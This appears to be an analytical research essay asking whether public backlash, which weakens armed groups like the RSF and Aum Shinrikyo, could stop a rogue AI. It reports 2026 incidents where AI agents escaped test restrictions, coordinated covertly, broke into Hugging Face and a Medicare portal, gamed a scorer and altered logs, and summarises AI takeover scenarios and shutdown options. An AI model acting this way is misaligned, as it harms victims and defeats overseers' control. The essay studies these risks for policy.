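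There is now fairly detailed evidence of who helped the RSF. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, presents evidence that an Abu Dhabi security company had hired hundreds of Colombian contractors since 2024 who went to fight beside the RSF. Contractors were in El Fasher when it fell. On 3 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that a transnational network had supplied the RSF with weapons, logistics, training and foreign personnel. The mission found that people and companies linked to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) played a significant role in the recruitment and financing. It also linked foreign-trained fighters to the massacres at El Fasher and, earlier in 2025, at the Zamzam displacement camp.

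The UAE denies arming either side. *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, includes that denial and puts more weight on the army's own conduct. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the army had used foreign-supplied drones to attack civilian places, including Yabus Market in Blue Nile state. This also matters for backlash, because people who fear both sides may not turn to the army for protection. AP notes that the mission described its findings on outside support for the army as preliminary.

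The RSF has faced some backlash. After its men looted Khartoum and villages in the central state of Gezira, thousands of civilians joined militias on the army's side, and the army retook Khartoum in March 2025. The army had also acquired more drones and other weapons by then, so it's hard to know how much the volunteers contributed. The RSF took El Fasher seven months after losing Khartoum.

The RSF still needs some Sudanese. It recruits heavily among Arab communities in Darfur, and its commanders have long profited from gold. But the families it attacked in El Fasher had no way to stop a shipment of weapons or a planeload of contractors. Their suffering could reduce the RSF's supplies only if it persuaded foreign governments to act. The UN investigators asked the Security Council to extend its arms embargo, and a draft American resolution would require all countries to stop supporting either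 side. Whether these measures work depends largely on governments and companies that deny involvement or have other reasons to continue their support.

### Aum Shinrikyo: no public to lose

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had very little public support and didn't need much. All 25 candidates it ran in the 1990 parliamentary election lost. But it had around 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained chemists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by some estimates. Devotees gave it their savings and property, and it ran a profitable chain of computer shops.

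On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least thirteen people and injuring thousands. Most of the victims were passengers or station staff who happened to be there.

Two days later, large numbers of police raided Aum's premises and seized chemicals and equipment. They arrested hundreds of members over the following months. On 16 May they found the leader, Shoko Asahara, hiding in a compartment at the group's compound near Mount Fuji. Members who were still free tried to release cyanide gas at Shinjuku station that month, but station staff prevented it. In October a court stripped Aum of its legal status as a religious organisation. Small successor groups survive, but Aum never regained the capacity for an attack like the one on the subway.

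The police could act against Aum directly, so stopping it didn't depend on public anger reaching its donors. Its laboratories were in buildings with addresses, its members used their own names, and one leader made the important decisions. The subway attack was also only one reason for the raids. Police were already preparing one after Aum kidnapped a man whose sister had fled the group, and Aum's leaders apparently hoped the sarin attack would disrupt it.

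The police could have acted much earlier. Aum members had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989. In June 1994 they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people, but investigators first suspected one of the poisoned residents. Aum's legal protection as a religion also made police cautious. The police were far more powerful than Aum throughout those years, but they couldn't use that power effectively until they worked out who was responsible.

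### The checklist

These cases suggest six things to check before predicting that public anger will bring a group down. The first four come fairly directly from RAND's list of tangible support.

| What to check | The group is vulnerable if | It is better protected if |
|---|---|---|
| People | It needs willing recruits who care how it treats civilians | It can conscript, hire foreigners or manage with a few loyal members |
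| Information | Local people know where its members are and warn them of danger | It has its own informants or surveillance, and outsiders know little about it |
| Money and supplies | Many donors or taxpayers can stop paying | It has a mine, a smuggling route, savings or an indifferent sponsor |
| Shelter | Its members hide among people who could expose them | It has a foreign refuge or territory it can defend |
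| Legitimacy | It needs votes, allies, legal status or a peace agreement | It wants only to survive, destroy or drive people out |
| Exposure to enemies | A capable opponent can find it and has the will to keep attacking | Its enemies are weak, divided or unable to identify it |

Backlash can bring down a group that is vulnerable in only one row, if angry people control something essential that the group can't replace or take by force. How long a replacement takes also matters. A rebel army that loses its village donors may find a new patron in a year, but that won't help if its neighbours reveal its headquarters tonight.

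Legitimacy is the easiest row to misjudge, because groups need it from different people. The Provisional IRA had to consider how donors in New York would react. Aum needed a legal status that a court could withdraw. The RSF depends more on its foreign suppliers than on the opinion of people in El Fasher, but a supplier worried about bad publicity could still restrain it.

The last row differs because an enemy can attack even a group that depends on nobody outside its own ranks. But willingness to use force isn't enough to win. RAND found that repression often gave governments the upper hand for part of a war, but a large majority of those governments went on to lose, including those in Somalia, Burundi, Tajikistan and Kosovo. Only two of the eight winning governments, Turkey and Croatia, used escalating repression and collective punishment in the decisive phase, and both also used many better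 methods.

Changes in the first two rows may be visible before a group collapses. RAND's study of how insurgencies end, by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, lists possible signs of a turning point, including rising desertion, defection and infiltration, and civilians' willingness to report insurgent activity. Falling approval in a national poll is a weaker sign, because most respondents may have nothing the group needs.

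Going through the rows for the group's enemies is also useful. In the summer of 2021, the Afghan government had more soldiers on paper than the Taliban had fighters. It also had an air force, and most Afghans interviewed said they disliked the Taliban. But the government depended on foreign money and mechanics, and when the mechanics left, many of its aircraft couldn't fly.

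## Would harm caused by an AI turn people against it?

A rogue AI probably wouldn't depend on villagers for shelter or on donors for money, so public anger might not weaken it much. To become angry with it in the first place, people would have to notice the harm, trace it to an AI, and blame the system itself as well as the company that made it or the person who used it. They would also have to think that the harm outweighed what they gain from AI. Otherwise they might put up with it, as most people put up with deaths on the roads.

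When an armed group bombs a market, everyone nearby knows about it, and the group may well claim the attack. An AI that hurt people while pursuing some other aim would have no reason to claim responsibility. In 2026, several AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into other computers. People's reactions to these break-ins provide some evidence on all four conditions, but it is fairly weak.

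### How long it took to notice

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said an autonomous agent was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and on 21 July the company admitted that the agents were its own (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026).

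The agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and one OpenAI team had seen some of them by the end of that month. The managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise what it meant. By the time OpenAI stopped the tests, the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

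OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The most common motive the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Until then the public had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

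A breach in Australia took even longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme. The agent opened private files containing general Medicare data, but Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach in August. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the company told the government only in September, through a low-level public email inbox, about a week after its chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister.

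The Australian government seems to have learned of the breach from the company whose agent had caused it, about three months late. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, but only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most people have probably heard of almost none of them.

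Once OpenAI knew about the two breaches, it could trace them fairly easily because it ran the agents and kept records of what they did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to one week, so outsiders still had to take much of its account on trust. Some agents also tried to alter the records to hide their cheating. The investigators saw them change a few logs, but not the transcripts the investigation relied on, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. If a more capable system did deceive investigators, they might not know whether to suspect a machine, an employee or a foreign government. Japanese police also had trouble identifying who was responsible for Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Matsumoto.

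### Blaming the company

OpenAI accepts that nobody told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Even so, most of the demands that followed were for action against AI companies. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded, which treats an AI like a gun whose owner is responsible for the harm it causes.

Americans seem to think much the same way. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

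Blaming the company makes sense because a court can fine a company but not a model. Blame can also lead the company to restrain the AI. After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the system mainly responsible and delayed other training. But blaming the company restrains an AI only while the company controls it. If an AI had copied itself onto other people's computers, punishing its maker would mostly affect the next model.

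### What the companies did

OpenAI paused part of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, when the company was moving resources into safety. In September another model reached the internet during training, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*), after tightening security and barring internet access for that training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

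Also in September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to coordinate on how fast they advance, and he promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less access than Altman had pledged. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unflattering.

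InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that at the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A few hours earlier, Amodei had put forward ideas for legislation on the pace of development. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would base them partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

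It is hard to say how much of this is backlash. OpenAI might have paused to repair its failed controls even without outside complaints. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks, but says it decided this independently of any security incidents. A company could also have other reasons for wanting its rivals to slow down. OpenAI complains that it paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

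### What the governments did

Australia reacted most strongly. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a rapid review in September, and on 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He plans a regulator that can impose large penalties, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a bill in 2027. The government is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI from doing serious harm. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had already recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies. However, parliament had set up that committee in August, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach.

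Much of the plan could still weaken. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government only "consider" making reporting compulsory, and notes that the government kept the review's findings secret. OpenAI apologised to parliament and, like Anthropic, said it would welcome a reporting law. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Albanese called the breach minor.

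In the United States, where OpenAI is based, the federal government did much less. President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. At the end of September he announced that six leading companies had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including work with independent auditors. The agreement mentions no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Congress had not agreed on a law either when Reuters published the article in October.

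### Whether a warning shot changes policy

People who work on AI safety call an incident a warning shot if it is serious enough to alarm people but mild enough to leave them time to act. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major one and "might be the last one we get".

Some people hope that such an incident would make politicians do what experts couldn't persuade them to do beforehand. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits well-publicised incidents with several changes in policy, including the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm in Britain's visa system and a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (2024) argues that companies have to act not whenever a system malfunctions, but when an incident troubles people enough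 to bring them together, as when an image-recognition system labelled a photograph of a Black couple as gorillas.

These examples show that an incident can change policy, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens, because they were chosen for having had an effect. We would also have to count the incidents that led to nothing, and METR's list suggests there are many. Even the effect on public opinion is uncertain. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, lists whether public controversies shift attitudes over time as a question for future research.

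Comparing Australia with the United States is more informative, though it is only one comparison. Both countries learned within a few months that OpenAI's agents had broken into computers, but only Australia is planning strict national rules. The victim there was the government, and OpenAI is a foreign company, so Australians had little reason to show it the leniency that people tend to show their own side. Their government was also already arguing with American AI companies about copyright, and it has no leading AI company of its own to protect. A warning shot may therefore have the most effect in countries that have the least to lose by acting on it. That would be discouraging, because the countries that build the most capable systems have the most to lose by slowing down.

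### What the polls show

Judging by the polls, Americans' opinions of AI barely changed after the incidents. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked the same question before and after. In March, 55 per cent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, 53 per cent did. Reuters asked voters in October whether AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, and got roughly the same answer as in August 2025.

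The table also compares figures from two different pollsters, which makes that comparison less reliable. The earlier figure comes from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and the later one from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Opinion | Before the incidents became public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
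| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI could put the future of humankind at risk (Reuters/Ipsos) | about the same in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% in May 2026 (Economist/YouGov) | 64% in October 2026 (AP-NORC) |

Polls of this size could miss a small change. Quinnipiac's margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. But a large shift like the one in Jordan after the Amman bombings would have been obvious. Americans' views of AI had worsened much more in the year before the incidents, when the share expecting it to do more harm than good rose by 11 points.

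One reason may be that most of them were already worried. In a May 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). In December 2025, eight in ten voters wanted AI to be developed carefully (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). An incident that confirms what people already believe won't change their answer to a pollster, but it may make them care more about the issue. Reuters describes AI as a significant issue in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, although jobs and data centres are a large part of the reason.

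Support for drastic action depends heavily on the question. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it is proven safe. In September 2026 Quinnipiac offered four answers about the pace of development. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until experts could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Many people will agree to a pause if they aren't offered something milder, so the lower figure in September doesn't mean that support for a pause had fallen.

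### Why these incidents are a weak test

Nobody died in either breach. The agents took data and passwords, and the direct victims were a technology company and a government website. Few people outside those organisations would have noticed any effect on their lives. Al-Qaeda turned Jordanians against it by killing guests at a wedding, whereas the Medicare breach was closer to a burglar reading some dull files and leaving.

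The agents were also only partly rogue. They pursued aims that OpenAI hadn't authorised, but in the Hugging Face case they did so mostly to cheat on a test, and OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening. By the time people heard about either breach, it was over and the company responsible was apologising, so they had no continuing threat to unite against.

If an AI openly killed hundreds of people and investigators could prove it, the reaction would almost certainly be much stronger than anything in 2026. Some of the hostility might spread to AI systems that had nothing to do with the killing, just as hostility after terrorist attacks can spread to people who had no part in them.

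### Why a worse incident might still provoke little anger

An AI could do a lot of harm without an obvious attack. It might steal money in small amounts, or give slightly bad advice to millions of people. Each victim would lose little and might not suspect a common cause. Gradual harm can still make people hostile if they expect it. In the October Reuters poll, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. But people worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, while only 30 per cent of people with jobs worried that it would make their own obsolete.

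People may care more about harm they can see near their homes. In the same poll, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of the opponents, 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use. Quinnipiac didn't offer fear of AI itself as a reason, so we can't tell how many would have chosen it.

People may also disagree about who is to blame, even when the facts are fairly clear. A company can call an incident an accident, as OpenAI did in Australia, and a user can say that the software did something he didn't ask for. Politics may widen the disagreement. In an AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. If an American AI caused a disaster while the president was arguing that the country needed AI to compete with China, some of his supporters might look for another explanation.

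Many people also rely on AI more while trusting it less. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent, and to analyse data from 17 to 27 per cent. Yet in an NBC News poll in early March, 57 per cent of voters said that AI's costs outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. An office worker may dislike AI and still be unable to finish her work on time without it. Employers and governments that have reorganised around AI would find it even harder to give up.

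Some users are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. People this attached to a model are probably a small minority. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 5 per cent of adults had used AI for companionship. That would still be roughly 13 million Americans, though most of them may not care which model they talk to.

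A rogue AI with devoted users would have something like an armed group's civilian supporters, and they might refuse to believe that it had hurt anyone. GPT-4o's users had some warning that it could be dangerous. In August 2025, the month users first protested to keep the model, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him while running GPT-4o. Users were still campaigning to keep it six months later.

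## Could public opposition stop a rogue AI?

Even if people noticed the harm, blamed the AI and wanted it stopped, they would weaken it only if they cut off something it needed or got someone else to do so. Villagers can deprive a rebel group of food and information. A rogue AI would need computers, electricity, money, physical labour and access to other people's systems, and ordinary people directly control little of that.

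### Who could cut it off

The most capable AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. The companies that own them can switch the machines off, and a government can order them to, but the public can do neither. People can oppose new data centres near their homes, as most Americans already do, but that only limits how many computers an AI could use later.

Electricity is similar. A grid operator can disconnect a data centre, and if backup generators take over, someone still has to deliver the fuel. Most households have no say in the grid connection or the fuel deliveries.

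Whether public opposition could cut off an AI's income depends on how the AI makes money. If it sold its services openly, customers could refuse to buy them. If it traded in financial markets, the other traders wouldn't know who they were dealing with and probably wouldn't ask. That income would protect it from public anger as a gold mine protects a rebel group. Banks could freeze its accounts, but they would have to identify them first.

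Ordinary people's most direct power over a rogue AI would be to withhold their physical labour. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, and other workers repair power lines and make chips. If a few hundred people in key jobs refused to work, they could do an AI more damage than a million people signing a petition. They would have to know what they were helping to run, though, and good pay might persuade some of them to carry on. Better robots would also make them easier to replace.

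An AI agent can act only where someone has given it an account or control of a machine, unless it breaks in. People who have given an agent access to their email can revoke it, so a boycott could have some direct effect. But companies and governments grant the most valuable permissions, such as control of a factory or a payment system.

| Need | What the public could do directly | What companies or governments could do |
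|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Oppose new data centres | Switch machines off, stop selling chips |
| Electricity | Very little | Disconnect data centres |
| Money | Stop buying, if they know who is selling | Freeze accounts, block payments |
| Physical labour | Refuse to work, if they hold the relevant jobs | Withdraw staff, disable robots |
| Access | Remove AI agents from their own accounts and devices | Revoke permissions, disconnect networks |

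Of the weaknesses on the earlier checklist, exposure to capable enemies would make a rogue AI most vulnerable, as it did Aum Shinrikyo. Public anger could help by pushing those enemies to act. But a company already determined to act wouldn't need the push, and a reluctant one might resist even strong public pressure.

### The case that anger wouldn't be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. They would only need to be able to do what a person working remotely can do, because there could be so many of them. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a single superintelligent machine. Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would want to overpower humanity and asks what would happen if they tried.

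His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Using a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number equals 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and is over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find more efficient ways to run, so their number might reach billions.

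These copies would at first run on other people's computers. Karnofsky accepts that if everyone realised what was happening, people could drastically reduce the AIs' numbers by shutting down the few places that hold most of the servers. He expects a large population of AIs to overcome this eventually, partly by recruiting human allies. A few allies might be enough, as a few committed members kept the Real IRA going after Omagh.

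He also states as a premise that AIs around the world would coordinate with one another, including many that people were relying on for help. This is a very strong assumption. If it is right, a rogue AI would avoid the desertions that ruined the GIA. The Hugging Face attack gives it mixed support, because many of the agents on the message board never joined in, though that doesn't mean they objected.

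In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a second argument, about people who use AI to seize power. Anyone staging a coup has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and coups have failed when enough of these people refused. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do their work, their refusal might no longer matter. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that won't help with a coup, and to check them for secret loyalties.

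For a rogue AI to benefit in the same way, machines would have to do the soldiers' physical work as well as their paperwork. The AI might not have to build those machines itself. A government that had replaced much of its army with robots would have removed the people most able to resist whoever ended up controlling the robots.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe how people could lose power without a coup or a hostile AI. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, even if each replacement seems sensible when it happens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a single dramatic advance in AI.

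A backlash would be particularly hard to mount against a rogue AI that took power without an open attack, because people would have nothing to react to and no obvious culprit. By the time they objected, machines might be doing most of the work, so a general strike might do little damage.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Public opposition could interrupt that progress, probably most effectively early on, while companies still needed workers and voters could still replace a government.

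### The case that people would still have a hold on it

All these arguments are strongest for a future in which AI needs very little from people. Until then, people run most of what it depends on. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) thinks an advanced AI would need five kinds of infrastructure to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He thinks it might survive in one region with only some of them. So people might be able to stop an AI from taking over the world without being able to get rid of it.

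This dependence also gives a rogue AI a reason not to attack too soon. If it wrecked the human economy before it could make its own chips and repair its own power lines, it would destroy its own supplies, as an armed group does when it burns the village that feeds it.

Defenders would also have their own AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND points out that a rogue system might have to find computers wherever it could and get past the defences on each one. Defenders could give their AI whole data centres. If an AI's ability depends largely on computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions defenders would place on their own system to keep it under control.

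Karnofsky considers a similar objection, that many companies and governments will have AI and so none will be able to dominate. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the defenders' AI would stay on their side. If it did, a rogue system would face opponents with similar abilities and more hardware, but if it didn't, giving the defenders more AI would make things worse. The break-ins of 2026 are a reason to doubt that it would stay on their side, though they fell far short of rival companies' models working together.

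Some researchers would rather make infrastructure harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure even from a superintelligent AI. The post notes that this would also protect against people who deliberately used such an AI. Gruetzemacher, drawing on the same line of research, argues that defenders don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get round. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical shut-offs that no hacker could override.

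Nobody has built these protections on the necessary scale, and Gruetzemacher says it is unclear which organisation could. If the protections worked, an AI would have to rely more on persuading people, which is less certain to succeed. Public hostility could then help directly, because a technician who hates the system is harder to recruit.

### What an emergency response would cost

Vermeer examines how the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to a rogue AI spreading around the world. He assumes the AI can survive without human maintainers and poses a catastrophic threat. He considers three options and finds serious problems with all of them.

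The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings also block much of the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The electricity grid would be more exposed, so the attack might cut power to hospitals while leaving many of the AI's computers intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

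The second option is to shut down the internet. According to Vox, people consider this drastic step because companies already run models like Claude and ChatGPT across several data centres, so shutting down one centre would not stop them. But engineers designed the internet to survive damage. It has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. The United States might find it easier to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based there. That system exists mainly for people's convenience, though, so a capable AI might manage without it.

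Even a successful internet shutdown would only slow or contain the AI. Responders would still have to remove it from the computers it was using, and organise this without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety and much of industry.

The third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue AI. One kind would spread through computers and use up the processing power it needed. Another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work, but they are speculative. The second kind might need as much independence as the rogue AI to succeed, and its operators could then lose control of it too.

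This is discouraging, but it doesn't mean that every rogue AI would be unstoppable. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He also assumes that the AI doesn't need human maintainers, though exploiting that need may be one of the best ways to stop one. His analysis is better evidence against waiting until a system has spread everywhere, and he concludes that governments should plan together beforehand and put prevention first.

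RAND also ran exercises to see how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

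During the first part, the participants struggled mainly because they didn't know whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for war with it. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to stop the AI from spreading. They couldn't easily do both. In the game, they learned who was responsible after a week, much sooner than the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach.

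Participants also thought the government had little ability to shut down robots and other connected machinery, and would need help from the companies that made and operated them, some of them foreign. In two of the exercises, they discussed what the public should do but never agreed. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that they would smash equipment needed to end the crisis. Four discussions of an invented crisis can't show how often a real response would succeed, but they suggest that an angry public could hinder the response as well as help it.

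### Getting control back

Gruetzemacher looks at what would happen after people lost control of AI. He follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report in counting only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He divides the possible responses into three classes.

| Class | Typical response | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate a system or shut down one data centre | Limited, though the AI may already have done serious damage |
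| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, parts of the network or robots | Severe economic damage and disrupted supplies |
| 2 | Shut down power and other critical infrastructure widely | Catastrophic, with billions of people losing reliable food, water or medical care |

Gruetzemacher suggests using a more drastic class once the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. This is a sensible warning against overreaction, but a government that took it literally might wait too long, because the harm still to come matters more than the harm already done. Officials would have to guess at that future harm. Gruetzemacher also wants very reliable confirmation of the threat before anyone uses Class 2 measures, and admits that it may not arrive quickly.

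If engineers restore power and networks after containing the AI but before removing it, they may restart the crisis. But the longer they wait, the more the shutdown hurts people. Gruetzemacher notes that reconnecting everything could be very tempting if the AI had gone quiet. The public would probably add to that pressure, since people who had demanded action against the AI might be demanding an end to the shutdown after two weeks without electricity.

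He therefore recommends preparing for the response as well as for the AI. Stockpiles of food and medicine, along with backup power, would make a shutdown less deadly, so leaders might be more willing to order one. He also proposes automatic cut-offs for AI systems that get out of hand by accident, similar to the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. These would be fairly cheap to introduce now. Stopping a system that resisted would require deliberate measures that stayed in place until people had confirmed it was gone.

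The plan leaves out how to detect a rogue AI and how countries would work together, which are two of the hardest problems. It also isn't a fully independent check on Vermeer's work, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it.

Some governments have begun to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Listing them makes officials somewhat more likely to recognise such an emergency, but it doesn't give them the means to shut down a rogue AI.

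### Whether opposition would come in time

Whether public opposition could stop a rogue AI depends partly on whether it becomes effective before the AI stops needing human operators. Opposition that could stop an AI this year might be useless against it next year if the AI no longer needed people by then.

In an invented example, public opposition takes 18 months to take effect. People need three months to establish what the AI did and three to organise, and the government then needs nine months to pass a law and three to enforce it. That leaves 18 months to spare if the AI needs human operators for 36 months from the start, but it is a year too late if the AI needs them for only 6.

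The result changes if a law already allows officials to order a shutdown. They still need three months to establish what happened, but can then act within a month.

| Time until opposition is effective | AI needs operators for 36 months | AI needs operators for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months, with a new law | In time, by 18 months | Too late, by 12 months |
| 4 months, with an existing law | In time, by 32 months | In time, by 2 months |

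Even if the authorities act in time, they might fail to find every copy of the AI. Opposition that comes too late to switch the AI off could still keep it from growing. For example, an AI might be able to run its own computers after six months but depend for years on factories run by humans to make new chips.

The events of 2026 suggest that companies can act much faster than governments once they understand what is happening. OpenAI stopped its agents within days of the alarm in July, while even Australia doesn't plan a bill until 2027. Legislation may take longer in the United States. A survey of 24 American experts in early 2025, reported in RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggests that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The survey predates the 2026 incidents, but Congress had still not agreed on a law by October 2026.

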